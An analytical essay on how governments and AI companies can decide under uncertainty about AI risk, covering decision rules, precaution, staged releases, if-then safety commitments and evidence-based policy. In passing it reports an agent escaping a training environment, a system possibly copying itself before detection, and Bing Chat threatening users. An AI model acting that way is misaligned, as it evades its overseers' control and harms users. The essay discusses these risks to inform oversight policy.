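*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

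Collecting more evidence helps less with AI than it would with a slower technology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models add to biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in. Reviews of the evidence also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The best models can now often finish a programming job that takes a person a day or longer. "Often" is a weaker claim than "reliably", but a minister relying on the February figure would still badly underestimate today's models. Bengio and colleagues now publish updates between editions because the field moves too fast for an annual report, as they explained in Transformer's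 *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

### Three decision rules

Experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so a leader can't simply look up the probability. Decision theory offers several rules for choosing anyway. Suppose a government can let a developer proceed with a powerful new system or delay it until safeguards improve. These invented numbers are the costs:

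| | The system is controllable | The system is not controllable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Proceed** | 0 | 100 |
| **Delay** | 10 | 20 |

If the system was already controllable, delay means a loss of 10 in missed benefits. If it wasn't, the loss is 20, because the developer also has to rebuild the system, but the delay prevents a disaster that would have meant a loss of 100.

The most common rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that the system cannot be controlled. The expected loss is 100*p* from proceeding and 10 + 10*p* from delaying. These are equal when *p* is one in nine, or about 11%, so under this rule the government should delay if it thinks *p* is higher.

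Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't use probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice available. A government that proceeds with an uncontrollable system loses 100 when it could have lost 20, a regret of 80. A government that delays a controllable one has a regret of 10. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is delay.

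A third rule looks only at the worst outcome. That is 100 for proceeding and 20 for delay, so it also favours delay.

Rules that ignore probability can lead to absurd choices. If the chance of losing control were one in a million, proceeding would have an expected loss of 0.0001, yet under both of these rules the government would still accept a loss of at least 10 to avoid the risk. The rules are more attractive when nobody can defend a particular probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a risk from AGI isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They oppose precaution on such speculative grounds, but a leader who accepted their point about probabilities could use minimax regret and favour delay.

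### What a rival does to the answer

Now suppose a rival is close behind and will build a similar system during the delay. If such systems are controllable, the rival takes the lead, and the loss from delay is 40. If they aren't, the rival's system probably causes the disaster instead, and the loss from delay is 90. The losses from proceeding stay the same.

| | No close rival | A rival close behind |
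| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of delay if controllable, if not | 10, 20 | 40, 90 |
| Expected cost favours delay when *p* is above | 11% | 80% |
| Greatest regret from proceeding, from delay | 80, 10 | 10, 40 |
| Minimax regret favours | Delay | Proceeding |
| Worst cost of proceeding, of delay | 100, 20 | 100, 90 |
| The worst-outcome rule favours | Delay | Delay, narrowly |

Two ministers could both put the chance of losing control at 30% and still disagree about whether to proceed. Both expect a loss of 30 from proceeding, but the one who sees no close rival expects a loss of 13 from delay, while the one who sees a rival close behind expects 55. They might argue about safety tests for months, although an intelligence estimate of the rival's chip supply would do more to settle their disagreement. The table holds the rival's behaviour fixed, but a rival that fears losing control might slow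 down if others did.

### Precaution

Governments and companies rarely fill in such a table. They use simpler rules, and the best known is precaution. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version forbids an activity until its backers show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for something close to this.

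Several AI companies followed the milder version in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic turned on its safeguards in May 2025 and says they proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers shows that a company also has to keep checking its safeguards.

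People agree most easily on precautions that cost little. If a measure would fully prevent a harm of 100, it is worth taking once the chance of that harm exceeds the measure's cost divided by 100. A filter that costs 1 is justified if the chance is above 1%, but a long pause that costs 40 is justified only if it is above 40%. A company that can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 30% therefore has a clear case for the filter but not for the pause.

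### Keeping options open

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. In the example without a close rival, the government could let the developer release the system to a few closely watched customers. Say this costs 4 if the system is controllable and only 28 if it isn't, because the developer notices the trouble and withdraws it. The limited release then has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of losing control is between about 5% and 43%. Its greatest regret, 8, is also lower than that of any other option.

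OpenAI did something like this in September by giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first. Withdrawing the model will get harder as more businesses build products on it, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale.

The calculation also depends on someone noticing trouble in time. If the system could copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed, the figure of 28 would be closer to 100. A staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during a test.

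### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what measure a particular test result will trigger. A sceptic and a pessimist can both accept one, because the sceptic expects that result never to occur. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues made this point in the journal *Science* in July 2025, noting that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use such protocols.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind for frontier AI in September 2023. If a model passed a stated level of capability, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Eleven companies have now followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

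The policy worked well for the safeguards Anthropic had described in detail, such as the biological ones. It worked less well in other ways:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either.
- Anthropic never clearly defined the safeguards for its highest levels. It had hoped to fill them in later, and then concluded that it might be unable to meet them without help from governments and other companies.
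- Declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

The pause was also less firm than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

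In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It kept its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports, and turned several of its stronger requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also raised its next threshold for automated research from a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic to one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year. Anthropic no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which the old threshold would have required.

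A developer can also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning line for automated research. Anthropic has also kept changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, were also critical at first, but they came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it is also a reason for governments not to rely on any company's promise to stop.

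### OpenAI's threshold for Astra

OpenAI's rule has two levels. At "High" capability, a model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. At "Critical", it also needs them during development (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). An internal advisory group recommends safeguards and a board committee provides oversight, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations.

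On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that OpenAI paused only some of its internal work on Astra.

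OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" before the tests were conclusive, which was a strength. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). The whole process took four weeks.

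OpenAI was rewriting the framework during those weeks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For safety, the company accepted new monitoring with a substantial compute overhead of about 20%. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise if it changes the wording while the promise applies. In April 2025, OpenAI had also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, 2025).

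A law could fix some of these weaknesses by specifying what happens when a test result is unclear, letting an outside body declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and applying any change to a threshold only to models whose training hasn't begun.

### Expiry dates and emergency powers

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because a mistaken rule expires by default. American politicians have mostly put expiry dates on limits to AI regulation. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The discussion draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze. Critics still feared that states would be unable to act while several new generations of models came out.

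Useful rules can expire too. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. If a licensing law for AI lapsed in the same way, developers could release models without a licence until Congress renewed it.

Governments can also prepare emergency powers before they need them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The halting power in the SAFE AI Act is still a proposal.

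Companies can move faster. In August, OpenAI adopted a rule to pause an activity if staff can't clear a safety alert within 30 minutes (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). When an agent escaped a training environment the next month, the company paused far more than the activity involved.

An emergency power is safer with an expiry date. When an American federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. An order to halt a model could have a similar limit.

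### Should governments wait for evidence?

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get.

Evidence about AI risks is slow to arrive partly because companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Governments that rely on companies to document risks voluntarily may therefore wait a long time for evidence.

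A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. A vehicle that fails one time in five still has a 13% chance of surviving nine flights in a row.

They also compare today's arguments with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, who told Congress in 1965 to wait for firmer evidence. The comparison shows how people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes one is doing so, and some predicted risks never appear.

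Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. California has since added several through SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto.

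Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on showing that a measure is needed and works. Most of the same group had argued in a 2024 essay that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They want regulators to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a criminal can already get the same instructions from a search engine, restricting a chatbot may achieve little, and screening orders for dangerous biological materials would probably do more. A government that rushes into a bad rule may also use up its political support and find the rule hard to repeal.

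Casper and colleagues complained that five of the essay's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The *Science* article discloses several such ties and acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies exploited uncertainty to delay action. It says policymakers shouldn't remain idle, but should encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

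The two groups now agree on much of what governments should do first. Casper and colleagues would make more of it compulsory, and they have the better argument, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason not to volunteer them. But they are too quick to call the burden of extra paperwork negligible. Reports take up the time of scarce safety staff, and a weak report can reassure officials who don't know how to read it.

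Both groups make a case for gathering evidence, but neither case covers what a leader should do if the evidence may arrive too late. Incident reports work well for frequent, repairable failures, but leaders can't rely on them for warning of an irreversible failure that has never happened before. A leader who wants to halt development for fear of such a failure has to defend an estimate of its probability and of the downsides of delay, including what rivals would do in the meantime.
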